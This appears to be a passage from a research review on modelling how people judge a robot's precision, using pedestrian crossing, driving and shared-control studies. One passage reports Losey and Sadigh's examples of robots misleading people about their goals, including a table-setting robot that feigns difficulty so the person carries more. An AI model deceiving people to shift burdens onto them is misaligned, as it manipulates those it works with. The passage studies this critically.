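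If the robot fixed μ at infinity, its best estimate of her λ would be zero. If it used a single coefficient for both players, the best value would be 0.13, which predicts her crossing rate so closely that the robot would have little reason to doubt its model.

Now suppose the robot makes it clear that it is yielding by stopping well short of the crossing. She then gets a sure 8 if she crosses and a sure 5 if she doesn't. The single-coefficient model predicts that she crosses 60 per cent of the time, while the model with her own precision set to 1 predicts 95 per cent.

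| Her λ | Her μ | Crosses when unsure of the robot | Crosses after a clear yield | Crosses when the robot clearly won't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.13 | 48% | 60% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 45% | 71% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 45% | 95% | 0.7% |

### Making the robot's intention clear

The two models justify different behaviour. If the robot thinks the pedestrian is erratic, it has good reason to keep its distance and little reason to communicate, since even a perfect signal would raise her chance of crossing by only 11 percentage points. If it thinks she is careful but distrustful, the same signal would raise that chance by 50 points.

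Suppose the robot saves four seconds whenever she crosses promptly, and braking early enough to make its intention clear adds one second. The single-coefficient model predicts that this signal would save 0.4 seconds on average, so the robot would not brake early. The two-coefficient model predicts a saving of 2 seconds. A robot that hesitates ten metres back without signalling clearly may leave her as unsure as before. A partial signal would still help. If it raised her estimate of the chance that the robot would yield from 60 to 80 per cent, she would cross 80 per cent of the time.

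A clear signal also helps when people trust the robot too much. A pedestrian with μ = 2 crosses 95 per cent of the time, even though the robot fails to yield 12 per cent of the time. If the robot clearly signalled that it would not stop, she would almost never step out. Such signals may matter more with machines than with people. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people expect language models to play rationally, whereas most laboratory studies of human opponents found that players underestimate each other.

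The last column of the table shows the danger of adding μ carelessly. If the pedestrian is looking at her phone and really has a λ of 0.13, she has a one in three chance of stepping in front of a robot that is not going to stop. A robot that has mistaken her for a distrustful but careful person would put this chance below 1 per cent. The robot should therefore give some probability to both explanations. With a 1 per cent limit on that risk, it could drive on only if the probability that she was careless were below about 1 per cent.

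### When the robot misjudges how people see it

A robot that models what people believe about it can also get those beliefs wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study this problem when people show a robot what they want. A literal person does the task well. A pedagogic person chooses actions to teach a robot that takes her behaviour literally. The robot can interpret either person as literal or pedagogic.

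In their example, the robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a literal person picks either with equal probability, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 33 per cent. A pedagogic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden, because a pedagogic person would have walked on it if it were allowed. This conclusion is far too strong if the person was not trying to teach anything.

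Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the four pairs for any task in which the person and robot share the same payoff:

pedagogic person and pedagogic robot ≥ pedagogic person and literal robot ≥ literal person and literal robot ≥ literal person and pedagogic robot.

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle step holds if trying to teach a literal robot never makes things worse. The researchers conclude that the literal assumption is more robust.

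The ranking guarantees only that the literal robot has the better worst case. If the four pairs score 10, 6, 6 and 5, a robot that assumes pedagogy scores 4 more than the literal robot with people who teach and 1 less with people who do not. It therefore does better on average even if only a quarter of people teach.

The stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. They moved through grids with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned the points a learner scored after seeing their demonstration. As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people inferred the rewards less accurately than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both learned from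 people who were teaching, though this difference was not significant.

Part of the reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A mixed model predicted people much better but did not improve the robot's inferences.

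The researchers give a small example of how this can happen. Of three people with goal A, two go left and one takes the middle route. Of six people with goal B, two take the middle route and four go right. A model that matches these frequencies exactly treats the middle route as no evidence about the goal, since a third of each group takes it. A second model wrongly predicts that two thirds of the B group take the middle route. It therefore gives B a probability of two thirds after seeing someone take that route, which matches the actual proportion, since two of the three people who take it have goal B.

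The second model makes better inferences only because it cancels an error in the robot's prior, which treats A and B as equally common although B is twice as common in these data. With the right prior, the accurate model also makes better inferences. A designer who adds μ can run into the same problem, and should check that it improves the robot's inferences about known goals as well as its predictions of movements.

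Lazarski and Fisac argue that a robot that treats people's actions as signals leaves them more control, because it responds more readily to what they do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The data from the 60 participants suggest a limit to this argument, since a robot can also respond too readily to something that nobody meant as a signal.

Their model has one coefficient for the person and another for the robot that she imagines, which is her attributed precision. In the block-building example, the robot gives the shape she wants a probability of 25 per cent, and she places a block at the side. With their formulas, a coefficient of 5 for the person, and one point gained or lost for each right or wrong block, the robot's new belief depends heavily on μ:

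| Precision she attributes to the robot | Robot's belief in the shape she wants |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 29% |

If she thinks the robot acts almost at random, she has little reason to signal, so her choice of block reveals little. The same is true if she thinks it always acts on its best guess, because a robot that took her literally would build the wrong shape whichever block she placed. The robot therefore finishes the right shape only in the middle row. Lazarski and Fisac's proof assumes a perfectly rational person, but with realistic people the robot also needs a reasonable value for μ.

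### Quantal responses in driving and shared control

Several models of driving include noisy players, but they usually tie a driver's beliefs about others to some other quantity instead of estimating those beliefs. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) describes drivers who reason to different depths. Each driver expects the others to reason one step less and to have the same λ, so μ always equals λ and a careful driver can't expect another driver to be careless.

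*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) uses quantal response equilibrium, in which each driver has correct beliefs about the other's choices, to predict when drivers on German motorways will cut into a gap of between 1 and 4.5 seconds. One driver chooses whether to cut in, and the driver behind the gap chooses whether to yield. The model uses recordings of traffic to estimate what drivers value. Unlike the leader in Tian and colleagues' model, the driver cutting in expects the other driver to respond noisily.

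Song's best models were right in more than 75 per cent of cases overall. Up to 51 per cent of the cut-ins they predicted took place, compared with 4.4 per cent for an earlier equilibrium model with payoffs set by hand. They predicted up to 49 per cent of the cut-ins that took place. The earlier model was designed for lane changes in general, and the new models also differed from it in learning their payoffs from data, so the comparison does not show how much the drivers' expectations of each other contributed.

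*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of equilibrium to simulate traffic for testing self-driving cars. The λ that best fitted human driving averaged 7.2, ranging from about 5.4 for left turns across oncoming traffic to 9.1 for merging on a motorway. Fitting λ to each situation improved the paper's measure of realism by 6 per cent over a fixed value of 10. Giving simulated drivers different values of λ also raised the score on a driving benchmark from 0.847 to 0.863.

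Pham and colleagues interpret the lower value for left turns as lower rationality. But a driver turning left has to judge whether oncoming cars will slow down, and the equilibrium assumes she judges this correctly on average. If drivers expect too little of each other, the fitted λ will fall even if they choose carefully.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) gives each driver a separate λ that depends on the distance to the point where their paths cross. But drivers learn more about each other's intentions as they approach, so a change in λ with distance may partly reflect a change in what they expect each other to do.

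*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) covers shared control, where a person and a robot steer together, and allows for people whose model of the robot is inaccurate. Its method calculates a set of possible human strategies in advance. In the simplest, the person ignores the robot. The robot's first strategy is the best response to that, and the person's next strategy is the best response to the robot's. During the task, the robot updates the probability of each human strategy by comparing the system's movement with what that strategy predicts, giving less weight to older observations.

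The robot then chooses the action that minimises the expected cost over all the strategies. In simulations of a standard control problem and a robot arm, this gave a lower cost than responding to the most likely strategy alone or averaging the robot's stored responses. The simulated people differed in how deeply they reasoned about the robot, not in how precise they thought it was. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues note that the method can't identify behaviour outside the set of strategies, so it would describe a person who distrusts the robot as some mixture of the strategies in the set.

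### Telling the two coefficients apart

As in the gambling game, many pairs of λ and μ produce the same crossing rate, such as those in the second and third rows of the pedestrian table. The crossing rate in the first row is so close to theirs that the robot would need about 800 observations, on average, to become 90 per cent sure that the pedestrian was distrustful rather than careless.

A clear yield is much more informative. If the robot starts with equal odds on the first and third rows, five crossings in a row after clear yields make it 91 per cent sure that she is careful. One refusal to cross makes it 89 per cent sure that she is not. Several kinds of data could help a designer separate λ from μ:

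- Choices with the robot absent, such as crossing an empty road or picking the shorter of two paths, depend on λ but not on μ.
- Choices after the robot has visibly committed itself also reveal λ, and they have the advantage of the same stakes as the choices the robot needs to predict.
- Stated expectations, such as how often she thinks the robot will stop, give a direct measure of the belief that μ represents.
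- Choices when a display gives the true odds of a yield show whether she would hesitate anyway because she dislikes risk.
- Repeated encounters with the same robot can change μ, while λ should stay about the same unless the task itself becomes easier with practice.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses 38 times out of 40 after a clear yield and 18 times out of 40 when the robot's intention is unclear. The first result gives a λ of about 1, and the second then gives a μ of about 0.2. If we treat λ as known, the 95 per cent interval for μ runs from about 0.05 to 0.37. The interval is wide but entirely below 1, so if the robot's precision is 1, she underestimates it.

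Both estimates still depend on the payoffs the designer assumes, including what the person thinks the robot gains by yielding. If she thinks it was built to hurry, she will expect it to yield rarely, however precise she believes it is.

### What the second coefficient costs

In an ordinary Boltzmann model, the designer can calculate the value of each action once and then try different values of β. In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other player does, which depends on the coefficients, so the designer must solve the game again whenever a coefficient changes. Pham and colleagues tried seven values of λ, which took 56 hours of computation on graphics processors. Trying each of those with seven values of μ would take 392 hours, because there would be 49 pairs.

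The robot also has to compute more during an interaction. *When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulates two cars at a junction without signals, where each driver is either aggressive or not and has one of two levels of rationality. A car that assumes the other driver knows its type only has to consider the other's four possible types, but if it allows that the other may be wrong about its type, it has to consider all 16 combinations of types.

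The extra work of allowing for the other car's mistake gave better estimates and higher rewards when both cars were aggressive but started with the belief that neither was, or the reverse. The simulated drivers always took the action they thought best, and the level of rationality affected only how they interpreted each other. The gain therefore came from correcting mistaken beliefs about aggressiveness, and the study does not show what a robot would gain from modelling mistaken beliefs about precision.

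*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) points out that when a person and a robot want different things, their game may also have many equilibria, and the robot would not know which one the person had in mind. It therefore uses approximations that can run in close to real time. A modest version for Tian and colleagues' monitor would give the leading driver three possible values of μ. This would raise the number of combinations from six to 12, since followers don't need a μ.

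μ is most useful when people are watching the robot and have to act before they know what it will do. μ doesn't help if the person ignores the robot. A pedestrian who hasn't seen the robot behaves the same whatever precision she would have attributed to it, and the extra coefficient only gives the robot another way to misinterpret her behaviour. μ also doesn't help the robot predict someone who can already see what it has done.

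### Trials with people

None of these studies of driving, shared control and assistance tested whether adding μ to a robot's model helped the people who dealt with it. The closest trials concern other beliefs about robots. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, had ten volunteers balance a simulated pendulum with a robot. In half the trials, the robot always helped. In the other half, it pushed the pendulum the wrong way at the start to make people think it would not keep the pendulum upright, so that they would take over.

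People did more of the balancing with the second robot (p < 0.001), although the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. They also misjudged that robot's goal. On a seven-point scale, they rated their agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright at 3.45, compared with 5.60 for the helpful robot. The experiment shows that a robot can change people's behaviour through what they believe about it. However, those beliefs were about the robot's goal, and both robots followed simple fixed rules without estimating what anyone believed.

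Losey and Sadigh also show how a robot could exploit such a model. In one example, a person and a robot are setting a table, and the robot deliberately brings only one plate. The person infers that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two herself. If the robot did all the carrying, its payoff would be 2.4 and the person's would be 4. By misleading her, it gets 2.8 and she gets 2. A designer who uses μ to decide when the robot should signal must therefore also ensure that its signals are true.

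A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) tested robots with correct or incorrect models of their partner's attitude to risk, using both simulated and real people as partners. When the model was incorrect, the team took more risks with risk-averse partners and fewer with risk-seeking ones. This supports the idea that a wrong model of a person can make a robot act against that person's preferences, but the study did not test beliefs about precision.

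A first test of μ could be small. The researchers would fit both models to people's crossings when the robot's intention was unclear, then have the robot clearly yield to new people. If the pedestrian example were realistic, about 12 people in 20 would cross under the single-coefficient model and 19 in 20 under the other. With 20 people, the chance of at least 17 crossing would be less than 2 per cent under the first model and about 99 per cent under the second. A second group would have to meet a robot that clearly was not going to stop, because mistaking a careless pedestrian for a distrustful one is most dangerous in that situation. For safety, this part would need a simulator or a barrier.
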